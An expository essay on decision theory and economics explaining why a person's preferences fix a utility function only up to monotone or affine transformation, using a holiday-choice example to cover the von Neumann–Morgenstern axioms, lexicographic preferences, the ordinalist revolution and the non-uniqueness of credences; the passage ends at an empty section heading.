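# Why human preferences do not determine a unique utility function

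## What a utility function is and what "unique" means

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option, with the higher number going to whichever of two options a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what consumers buy and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Philosophers use them to state what makes a choice rational.

"Utility" originally meant the tendency of a thing to produce benefit or pleasure. Jeremy Bentham used the word this way, and W. S. Jevons brought that sense into economics in the nineteenth century. Later economists, as Broome recounts in *‘Utility’* (1999), used it to mean a person's good itself rather than the tendency to produce it. Vilfredo Pareto then objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should keep to comparisons of more and less. According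 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists had explained preferences by the utility that options yield, but Pareto's argument led them to start from preferences and construct numbers to match, as they do now.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a person choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Her preference relation is the set of her judgments that one option is at least as good as another. She is indifferent between two options if she finds each at least as good as the other. She strictly prefers one option to another if she finds the first at least as good as the second, but not the second at least as good as the first.

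Her preferences are complete if she can compare every two options. They are transitive if, whenever she finds one option at least as good as a second and the second at least as good as a third, she also finds the first at least as good as the third. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. If she preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, no utility function could represent her preferences, because Amsterdam's number would have to be larger than itself.

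Completeness is a plausible assumption for a choice among three holidays, but much less plausible for larger questions. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Whether this makes her preferences incomplete depends on what a preference is. If her preferences are whatever she would choose, they are complete almost by default, because she would pick one option if forced to. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and on that view her preferences can be incomplete, because she may have no judgement about which outcome is worse.

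So far the options have been certain. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, for instance a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose the holidaymaker is indifferent between that ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 3/4, so Bangkok must also have utility 3/4. A utility function represents her as maximising expected utility if ranking all lotteries by their expected utility matches her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists if her preferences satisfy some further axioms. The most disputed is independence, which requires that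 her preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

### Unique up to what?

A utility function is never the only one that represents a person's preferences, so when decision theorists call one unique, they mean unique up to a class of transformations. Every function that a transformation in the class can produce from it represents the preferences equally well, and no other function does. Here are three candidate utility functions for the holidaymaker.

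| Option | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the ticket (3/4 Cardiff, 1/4 Amsterdam) | 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |

All three columns rank the holidays correctly. If we only need to represent her ranking of holidays she would get for certain, any column of numbers that keeps the order works equally well. Her utility function is then unique up to monotone transformation, meaning that any strictly increasing change to the numbers still represents the same ranking. This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters.

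In the last row, u and 4u + 1 each give the ticket and Bangkok the same number, which matches her indifference between them. The function u² puts the ticket well above Bangkok, so it does not represent her preferences. The functions that do represent them differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. (Some authors call this a positive linear transformation.) The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Cardiff's score of 5 means nothing by itself. But the relative size of differences is fixed. On both u and 4u + 1, Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as Cardiff is above Bangkok. Utility is called cardinal when the relative size of differences is meaningful in this way.

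Even the smaller class depends on a convention. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*, that one could just as well use the square of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and describe the person as maximising the expected value of its square root. The column for u² fails only because the last row takes a plain average. A claim that a utility function is unique is therefore incomplete without the rule by which the numbers represent the preferences and the class of transformations that rule allows.

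### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that human preferences do not determine a unique utility function may mean that many functions fit the same preferences, that no function fits them, or that some function underlies a person's behaviour but the behaviour does not reveal which. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one frequently does not support another.

Many utility functions fit any person's preferences, even if that person is perfectly consistent. The holidaymaker in the table has broken no axiom, and she still has infinitely many utility functions, because rescaling a function leaves the preference ordering unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this as unproblematic for the same reason. It doesn't by itself show that humans lack a utility function, just as having two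 thermometer scales doesn't show that a room lacks a temperature. It does cause trouble when adding one person's utilities to another's, because each person's unit is arbitrary.

The claim that no function fits is much stronger, and it needs evidence that people actually depart from the axioms. Some departures rule out more than others. A cycle rules out every utility function, but a gap in the preferences does not. If the holidaymaker could not compare Bangkok with Cardiff but preferred both to Amsterdam, we could number Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff either 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2. Each numbering would respect every preference she has, though it would add a comparison she never made. Violations of independence are also milder than cycles. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices between lotteries that many people make and that no expected utility function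 can represent. Those two choices contain no cycle, so an ordinal function can still represent them, and "humans have no utility function" overstates the finding.

Whether preferences form a cycle depends on what counts as one option. Thoma's *Decision Theory* discusses the worry that any cycle disappears once the options are described finely enough. If Amsterdam is split into "Amsterdam when the alternative is Bangkok" and "Amsterdam when the alternative is Cardiff", the holidaymaker's cycle becomes an ordinary ranking of four things. If such splitting were always allowed, no behaviour could violate transitivity, and the existence of a utility function would be trivial. Broome therefore adds rules about which differences a rational person may care about. Without some such limit, the claim that no utility function fits a person's preferences cannot be tested.

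Armstrong and Mindermann give the sharpest statement of the claim that behaviour does not reveal the utility function. They write about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function, which plays the role of utility, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and stands for all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Less artificial planners can also fit the same behaviour to different reward functions. A woman who books Cardiff every year may like it best and choose well, or she may like it least and reliably pick the option she likes least. Watching her for longer will not help,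 since the proof already assumes an observer who can predict everything she does.

The proof applies even to a flawless chooser, as long as the observer doesn't assume that the chooser is rational. If people showed no systematic errors, though, an economist could reasonably assume that they choose what they want, which would rule out the strange rival explanations of their behaviour. Evidence of bias makes that assumption hard to keep.

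A related problem remains even if we grant the assumption. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone cannot show what makes a person better off, even with unlimited data and complete rationality, because well-being can depend on the menu as well as on the item chosen. A person who takes candy when offered candy or an apple might be happier if offered only the apple, because the candy tempts her. Letting her choose between the two menus would not settle whether this is true, since she may refuse the apple-only menu to avoid admitting that she is weak. Her choices would then be the same as those of somebody who feels no temptation. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that menus do not matter in themselves, which may often be sensible but is not supported by any observed choice. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that, with reasonable added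 assumptions, choices can still reveal both what people want and where they go wrong.

### Utility as summary, as welfare and as standard

A person's choices may fit no utility function, and they may also not reveal which utility function she has. Both can be true of her only if "utility" means something other than a summary of her choices, as it often does.

Constructivists, in Thoma's terminology, hold that utility is nothing more than whatever numbers represent a person's preferences, or the choices that express them. On this view, someone whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function, and it makes no sense to ask which one she really has. Realists take utility to be a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. On their view, she still has utilities but fails to maximise them. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) observes that philosophers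 typically favour the psychological reading and economists the other, which probably explains some of the misunderstanding between them.

In a different sense, utility measures welfare, or how good an option is for the person. Broome thinks using the same word for different senses has done real damage, and his main example is risk. Suppose the goodness of a day for somebody is the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If expected utility measures her good, one hour for certain must be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none, which Broome finds implausible. Expected utility theory does not require this. If her utility is the square root of the hours, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. She therefore maximises expected utility by preferring the certain hour, even though her utility is not proportional to her good.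 Arrow made the same point in 1951, warning that treating utility as a measure of good would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed and held that these utilities express how much a person's goals matter to her. Broome replies that this argument depends on the word "utility", but grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available.

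So a claim can hold for one meaning of "utility function" and fail for another. A perfectly consistent chooser's preferences have a summary that is unique up to positive affine transformation, but her choices may not determine her welfare. A person whose holiday choices form a cycle has no such summary, but there may still be a fact about which of the three trips would do her the most good.

Utility can also serve as a standard of rationality. The axioms are then conditions that preferences ought to meet, and a person who violates them is not a counterexample, because people can fall short of a standard they accept. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked subjects which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider where the two conflicted. Many wanted to follow the axioms and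 changed their choices to do so. This is decent evidence that some inconsistent choices are mistakes by people's own standards, but it does not show that the axioms are the correct standard for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends, but lists four serious challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

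Accepting the standard would not determine a person's utility function either. The axioms rule out some combinations of preferences, but they don't specify what a person should want. The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them. Each reversal gives a different transitive ranking, with a different city on top.

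## What a preference ranking fixes: monotone transformations

Suppose the traveller removes the cycle in her preferences and settles on one ranking of the three cities. Any numbers that preserve the order represent that ranking. Lecture slides from Columbia University include a theorem that states this precisely.

Let u be a utility function that represents a person's ranking, and let v be another assignment of numbers to the same options. Then v represents the same ranking exactly when there is a function T, strictly increasing on the values u takes, such that v(A) = T(u(A)) for every option A.

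If T is strictly increasing, then u and v = T(u) order every pair of options the same way, because v(A) is larger than v(B) whenever u(A) is larger than u(B), and v(A) equals v(B) whenever u(A) equals u(B).

For the other direction, suppose that u and v both represent the ranking. To build T, for each value r that u takes, pick an option A with u(A) = r and let T(r) = v(A). The choice of A doesn't matter, because if u(B) is also r, the person is indifferent between A and B, so v(A) = v(B). To see that T is strictly increasing, take two values r < s and options with u(A) = r and u(B) = s. The person strictly prefers B to A, so v(A) < v(B), which means T(r) < T(s).

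T only has to be increasing on the values that u takes. For example, squaring keeps the order of 0, 0.75 and 1, the numbers we gave Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. If we had numbered the cities −1, 0 and 1, squaring would have given Amsterdam and Cardiff the same number.

### When a ranking has a utility function

The theorem relates utility functions to one another but doesn't guarantee that one exists. For finitely many options, one exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive. One such function assigns each option the number of options that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is, so A's number is no lower. If A is strictly better than B, A's number is higher, because it includes A itself, while B's does not include A.

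Counting fails when there are infinitely many options, as when a consumer can buy any quantity of each good. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and Gérard Debreu in 1954 with the exact condition for a utility function to exist in this case. The condition requires a countable set of options, meaning one that we could list as first, second, third and so on. Whenever the person strictly prefers A to B, this set must contain an option D such that A is at least as good as D and D is at least as good as B.

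We can build a utility function from such a set of markers by giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An option scores a marker's weight if it is at least as good as the marker, and scores it again if it is strictly better. Suppose the person strictly prefers A to B, and the marker D lies between them. If D is strictly better than B, A scores D's weight at least once and B doesn't score it at all. If D is exactly as good as B, A scores the weight twice and B once. A scores at least as much as B on every other marker, so A's total is higher. Conversely, any ranking that real numbers can represent has a countable set of markers, essentially because a fraction lies between any two real numbers and there are only countably many fractions.

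Economists usually ensure this condition holds by assuming that preferences are continuous, which means that if a person strictly prefers one bundle of goods to another, a small enough change to either bundle won't reverse the preference. Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles have a continuous utility function. Herman Wold had attempted a similar proof a decade earlier, but it contained errors, according to Moscati's *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (2005).

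### Lexicographic preferences

A person can have consistent preferences that no real-valued utility function represents. For example, a traveller might rank trips by hours of sunshine, and consider how much money she will have left only when two trips offer the same sunshine. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter at which they differ. If sunshine and money can each take any value from zero upwards, no real-valued utility function can represent the traveller's ranking.

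Her preferences are complete, because any two different trips differ in sunshine or, if not, in money. They are also transitive. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A has at least as much sun as C. If A has more, she prefers it to C. Otherwise all three trips have the same amount of sun and she ranks them by money, so A is still at least as good as C.

Suppose that some function u represented these preferences. For each amount of sunshine r, she prefers a trip that leaves her with £1 to one that leaves her with nothing, so u(r, 0) < u(r, 1), and there is a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different amounts of sunshine cannot overlap, because she prefers a sunnier trip to a less sunny one regardless of how much money each leaves her. Each gap contains a fraction, so picking one from each gap would give every amount of sunshine a different fraction. But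 one can list all the fractions in a single sequence, and Georg Cantor proved that no sequence lists all the real numbers. There are therefore more amounts of sunshine than fractions, so u cannot exist.

Debreu published this result in 1954, the year in which, according to Moscati, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen introduced the paradox. The result holds because the ranking is too large to fit within the real numbers, not because it lacks ties. Mandler constructs preferences that strictly rank every pair of bundles and still have a real-valued utility function. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza 2015) represents the same kind of ranking as Debreu's by u = r + εs, where r is the sunshine, s the money and ε an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. No sum of money, multiplied by ε, can make up for a shortfall in sunshine.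 Even this function is not unique, since ε can be any of uncountably many infinitesimals.

The example shows that completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function in general, but it does not show that any actual person lacks one. If the traveller notices sunshine only to the nearest minute, she has an ordinary utility function, the number of minutes plus s/(1 + s). The second term is always less than 1, so it only breaks ties. Anyone whose perception is limited in this way also has a utility function.

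### What survives a change of numbers

A monotone transformation preserves anything that we can define from the order alone. For example, an indifference curve joins all the bundles that a person finds equally good, so a transformation changes the number attached to the curve but not its position.

Monotone transformations also preserve the rate at which a consumer would exchange one good for another. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, called this the marginal rate of substitution and defined it as the quantity of one good that just compensates a person for losing a marginal unit of another. Suppose a consumer has x apples and y loaves of bread, and u = xy represents her preferences. Her marginal utility of apples is the rate at which utility rises as she gets more apples. The following four functions represent her preferences when both quantities are positive.

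| Utility function | Marginal utility of apples | With more apples, it | With more bread, it | Loaves that compensate for an apple (per unit, for small losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y² | 2xy² | rises | rises | y/x |
| xy | y | stays the same | rises | y/x |
| ln x + ln y | 1/x | falls | stays the same | y/x |
| −1/(xy) | 1/(x²y) | falls | falls | y/x |

The rate of exchange in the last column never changes because it is the ratio of the two goods' marginal utilities. If v = T(u) and T has a positive slope, each good's marginal utility under v is its marginal utility under u multiplied by that slope, so the slope cancels in the ratio.

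A preference ranking does not determine whether marginal utility diminishes. The table shows the same preferences with rising, constant and falling marginal utility, so the ranking cannot establish what economists had long treated as a law, that each further apple adds less utility than the one before. Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth's test for complementary goods fails for the same reason. They called two goods complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. By that test, apples and bread are complementary in the first two rows, unrelated in the third and competitive in the fourth.

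A preference ranking does not fix differences in utility either. Hicks and Allen number successive positions on a scale of preferences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The steps are equal in the first series and grow in the second, but no choice between the positions could be evidence for one series over the other.

A preference ranking also does not determine whether utility is a sum of separate parts for each good. The function ln x + ln y is the sum of a part for apples and a part for bread, but xy is not, although both represent the same consumer's preferences. According to Moscati, Pareto recognised that only linear transformations preserve this additive form. An economist who insists on it therefore narrows the class of permitted functions by adding a requirement that does not come from the consumer's ranking.

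A preference ranking does not fix how average utilities compare, and this has the largest consequences for the rest of the theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another pair has utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the four options keep their order, but the second pair now averages 5 and comes out ahead. We therefore cannot infer from a ranking of the four options whether a person would rather have a coin toss between the first pair or one between the second. We would have to ask, and the answer would be a further preference that does not follow from the ranking.

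### How order came to be enough

In the 1870s, W. S. Jevons and Léon Walras built the theory of demand on marginal utility, assuming that it diminishes and that the utility of each good is independent of the others. By the 1890s, utility's lack of a unit had become an embarrassment. Irving Fisher pointed out that market equilibrium depends only on which exchanges leave people indifferent. Pareto went further in his *Manual of Political Economy* and showed that conduct can reveal a scale of preferences but not a particular utility function behind it. Hicks and Allen say that many readers missed the importance of this proof because he put it in a mathematical appendix.

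Pareto himself continued to use diminishing marginal utility and his test for complementary goods, even though both depend on which numbers are chosen to represent preferences. Eugen Slutsky concluded in 1915 that we cannot tell from people's behavior whether marginal utility rises or falls, but economists largely ignored his paper until the 1930s.

Hicks and Allen set out to rebuild the theory without these leftovers. They dropped marginal utility and started from the marginal rate of substitution. A consumer facing market prices does best where that rate equals the ratio of the prices, because otherwise she could gain by buying more of one good and less of the other. They then showed how her purchases respond to a change in price:

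price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution

Here k is the share of income she spends on the good. The income elasticity is the percentage rise in her purchases when her income rises by one per cent, and the elasticity of substitution measures how readily she replaces other goods with this one. The consumer in the table spends half her income on apples, and both elasticities equal 1, so a one per cent fall in the price of apples raises her purchases of them by about one per cent. We can work all this out from her indifference curves without choosing among the four functions. In *Value and Capital* (1939), Hicks brought utility functions back as ordinal ones, and this became the standard theory.

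The theory still requires that a person who keeps giving up apples for bread wants more and more bread for each apple, but it can no longer explain why. Our consumer, starting with four of each, would want one and a third loaves for the first apple, two and two thirds for the second and eight for the third. Under Jevons's assumptions, diminishing marginal utility guaranteed this pattern. Hicks and Allen could only assume it, on the grounds that stable equilibrium needs it and that no significant facts had yet counted against it. Paul Samuelson objected in 1938 that the assumption seemed to rest on the psychology they wanted to remove. Lin and Peng (2021), in *A Rehabilitation of the Law of Diminishing Marginal Utility*, still describe a dilemma in which economists must give up either ordinality or common-sense notions such as diminishing marginal utility.

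Other critics were more concerned with policy. Edgeworth had defended measurable utility because theories of public finance relied on it. Hicks and Allen replied that those theories could be recovered as a special case by adding an ethical postulate. But according to Ackerman (1997), the ordinalists of the 1930s declared comparisons of utility between people neither necessary nor possible. Cooter and Rappoport argue in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* that economists had changed the questions they asked, not made progress on the old ones. Davis (1990), in *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*, largely agrees, but attributes the change to the belief, then fashionable in philosophy, that value judgements merely express feelings.

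Strength of preference may exist even though demand theory can do without it, as Hicks and Allen showed, and choices among bundles do not reveal it, as Pareto showed. Pareto also raised the possibility that people can rank changes, judging for example that moving from A to B would be a bigger improvement than moving from C to D. If people can make such judgements consistently, the judgements carry information about differences that no ranking of A, B, C and D contains. *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces the modern notion of cardinal utility to the debate Pareto started, contrary to the popular story that economists had the notion first and then gave it up.

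Some assumptions about utility require more than a ranking but less than a full cardinal scale. In *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, Mandler (2006) compares assumptions by how much measurement each requires and finds that concavity, a general form of diminishing marginal utility, is one of these intermediate cases.

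## What choices between lotteries add: affine transformations

A ranking of holidays doesn't show how far apart the three cities are in the traveller's preferences. We can learn something about the spacing from the traveller's indifference between Bangkok and the ticket, which gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey suggested measuring desires this way in 1926. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem states which preferences can be measured like this.

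### The four axioms

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them. To mix two lotteries, we take a weighted average of the chances they give each outcome. If a fair coin decides whether the traveller gets Bangkok or the ticket, she faces a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam. Treating the coin toss and the ticket as a single lottery assumes that the person cares only about consequences and can work out the probabilities of a compound lottery, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* states. Someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws would violate this assumption.

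The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third is continuity. If she strictly prefers lottery L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is strictly better than M, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse. So no outcome can be so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for the sake of a gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

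The fourth axiom is independence. For any lotteries L, M and N and any probability a above zero, she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds aL + (1 − a)N at least as good as aM + (1 − a)N. Suppose a coin toss gives her N on tails and her choice of L or M on heads. Her choice shouldn't depend on N, since N makes no difference if the coin lands heads. Allais's pair of choices violates this axiom.

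Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents them by expected utility, and that function is unique up to positive affine transformation. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as written, and Li's printed continuity axiom is too strong. It applies even when M is as good as L, and then requires some mixture of L and N to be strictly better than L. Independence rules that out, so only someone indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all the printed axioms. Requiring strict preferences among L, M and N, as above, removes the problem.

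### Building the scale

We give Cardiff, the best outcome, a utility of 1 and Amsterdam, the worst, a utility of 0. For each number t between 0 and 1, let the t-ticket be the lottery with a chance t of Cardiff and 1 − t of Amsterdam. The traveller prefers tickets with a higher t. For example, the 0.6-ticket and the 0.5-ticket differ only in a tenth of the probability, which goes to Cardiff in the first and to Amsterdam in the second. By independence, her preference between the tickets depends only on that difference, so she prefers the 0.6-ticket.

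By independence, every lottery over the three cities is at least as good as Amsterdam and no better than Cardiff. So as t rises from 0 to 1, the t-ticket goes from being no better than a given lottery to being at least as good. By continuity, it cannot go from worse to better without being equally good at some t, so exactly one ticket is as good as the lottery. We define the lottery's utility as that ticket's t. Bangkok is as good as the 0.75-ticket, so its utility is 0.75.

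These numbers rank lotteries correctly, because better lotteries match better tickets. We still have to show that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Consider an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with the 0.75-ticket without making the lottery better or worse. The traveller now has a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.375, the average of Bangkok's 0.75 and Amsterdam's 0. For any lottery, we can replace each outcome with its ticket and add up the chances of Cardiff, and the total is the expected utility.

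We never asked the traveller about this last lottery. The axioms imply that she finds it exactly as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. If she doesn't, her preferences violate at least one of them.

### Why only affine transformations survive

Suppose that u and v both represent the same preferences by expected utility. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, with b strictly better than w. Take any outcome z, and let t be the chance of b in the lottery over b and w that is exactly as good as z. Each function must give z and that lottery the same expected utility:

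u(z) = t·u(b) + (1 − t)·u(w)

v(z) = t·v(b) + (1 − t)·v(w)

The first equation gives t = (u(z) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)). Putting this into the second gives

v(z) = αu(z) + β, where α = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and β = v(w) − αu(w).

The number α is positive because both functions assign b a higher value than w. Neither α nor β depends on z, so the same two numbers convert u into v for every outcome. For the traveller's second scale, 4u + 1, the formulas give α = 4 and β = 1.

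Conversely, if v = αu + β and α is positive, then u and v rank all lotteries in the same order, because probabilities sum to one and so each lottery's expected utility under v is α times its expected utility under u, plus β. If the person is indifferent between all lotteries, both functions are constant and differ only by an added constant.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves uniqueness without assuming a best or worst outcome, which is useful for sums of money, since there may be no best or worst amount. He sets the scale using any two options x and y, with x strictly better than y. If z lies between them, the argument above applies. If z is better than x, we find the mixture of z and y that is as good as x and solve the two equations for the utility of z.

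We can also state the result without mentioning transformations. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) rescales an expected-utility function by subtracting the utility of the worst outcome and then dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities. After this rescaling, all the functions that represent the traveller's preferences by expected utility are identical, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1.

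Other increasing transformations keep the order of the cities but imply different preferences between lotteries. If we cube the scale, Amsterdam stays at 0 and Cardiff at 1, but Bangkok falls to about 0.42. The ticket still has an expected utility of 0.75, so the cubed function wrongly implies that she strictly prefers the ticket to Bangkok. It would fit a traveller who would give up Bangkok for any ticket with more than a 42 per cent chance of Cardiff. Taking the square root, which is MIT OpenCourseWare's example, raises Bangkok to about 0.87 and wrongly implies that she prefers Bangkok to the ticket.

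### Another rule for combining the numbers

The proof assumed that a lottery's value is the ordinary average of its outcomes' values. Under a different rule, numbers that are not affine in u can represent the same preferences.

Let v = exp(u), and rank lotteries by the geometric mean of v, weighted by probability. To compute this mean, we raise each outcome's v to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

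v(O₁)^p₁ × v(O₂)^p₂ × … × v(Oₙ)^pₙ = exp(p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ))

The right-hand side is the exponential of the lottery's expected utility. The exponential function is strictly increasing, so the geometric mean of v ranks all lotteries exactly as the expected value of u does. The table compares this rule with some others.

| Numbers | Rule for lotteries | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Ticket | Implied preference |
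|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | ordinary average | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | indifferent |
| u³ | ordinary average | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.75 | ticket |
| exp(u) | ordinary average | 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 2.29 | ticket |
| exp(u) | geometric mean | 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 2.12 | indifferent |
| u³ | cube of the average cube root | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | indifferent |

The first, fourth and fifth rows describe the same traveller, but the spacing between the cities differs. On u, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. On exp(u), it is about 1.9 times as large. On the cubed scale, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is larger.

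*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, generalises the example. For any continuous, strictly increasing function f, the f-mean of a lottery applies f to each outcome's number, averages the results by probability, and then undoes f. Taking f as the logarithm gives the geometric mean, and f(v) = −1/v gives the harmonic mean. Each mean has its own version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with the same axioms. None of these means can represent a person who violates the axioms, so choosing among them changes only the notation, not the range of behaviour the theory can describe.

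The rule also determines which transformations of v preserve preferences. With the geometric mean, we can raise v to any positive power and multiply it by any positive constant without changing any preference, because this is a positive affine transformation of log v. Adding a constant to v can change the ranking under the geometric mean, but not under the ordinary average.

Defining "utility" as the numbers whose ordinary average a person maximises restores uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, defines it this way, adding that only the behaviour is real and that utility functions merely describe it. This is a good definition, but the uniqueness then comes partly from the definition, as Arrow implied in his remark about squaring the scale. The traveller's choices alone don't show that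 Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as Cardiff is above Bangkok.

### Trading probabilities against utilities

So far the traveller has known the probabilities. In most decisions she has to rely on her own degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if her preferences between such gambles satisfy his axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Her choices then seem to reveal what she believes and what she wants.

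Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that preferences do not determine a unique set of degrees of belief. Suppose the probability function that Savage's theorem assigns a traveller gives rain in Cardiff a probability of 0.4. A visit there has a utility of 0.2 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.68. Replace every probability p with c = 9p + 1. Rain then gets 4.6 and dry weather 6.4. These add up to 11, but a certainty gets only 10, so c violates the laws of probability. If we subtract 1 from each credence before multiplying it by the utility, however, the visit scores 3.6 × 0.2 + 5.4 × 1 = 6.12, which is nine times 0.68. Every other gamble's score is also nine times its expected utility, so the traveller's preferences fit c as well as they fit p.

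Zynda criticized an argument that rational people must have credences that obey the laws of probability. According to that argument, a rational person's preferences satisfy axioms like Savage's, and anyone whose preferences satisfy those axioms has such credences. But the theorem shows only that we can represent the person as having such credences. We can equally well represent the person as having credences that violate the laws of probability, as long as we also change the rule that combines credences with utilities.

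Zynda's example keeps the utilities fixed. We can instead keep the usual rule and change both the probabilities and the utilities, if we let an outcome's utility depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Here are two travellers deciding how to bet on Cardiff's weather.

| | Probability of rain | Value of a prize if it rains | Value of the prize if it is dry | Probability × value, rain | Probability × value, dry |
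|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second traveller | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both travellers would rather win the prize if the weather is dry than if it rains. The first thinks dry weather is more likely, while the second expects rain but cares six times as much about prizes when it is dry. If the same factors apply to every prize, they will agree about every bet on the weather, because expected utility depends only on the products in the last two columns.

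*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general recipe. Start with a probability function p and a utility function u that represent someone's preferences. Let c be any other probability function that gives a positive probability to every state to which p does. Then let the utility of an outcome x in a state s be

v(x, s) = (p(s) / c(s)) · u(x).

Multiplying v(x, s) by c(s) gives p(s)u(x) again, so no gamble changes its place in the ranking.

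Savage's axiom of state neutrality requires only that a person rank outcomes the same way in every state. It excludes somebody who prefers a swimsuit to a coat in dry weather and a coat to a swimsuit in the rain. The second traveller satisfies it because she always ranks the prizes in the same order, though she cares about them more when it is dry. The probability function in Savage's theorem is therefore unique only among representations in which utility does not vary with the state. Lotteries with stated odds would not help either. Lotteries that pay out only in the rain show how she spaces the prizes in the rain, and lotteries that pay out only in dry weather show how she spaces them when it is dry, but neither kind shows how the two scales compare in size.

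This is a more serious problem than the geometric mean, because utility that varies with the state is ordinary. Most people would enjoy a free boat trip more on a dry day than on a wet one. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg say that utilities that don't depend on the state are unlikely to describe people like us correctly.

### Realist and constructivist replies

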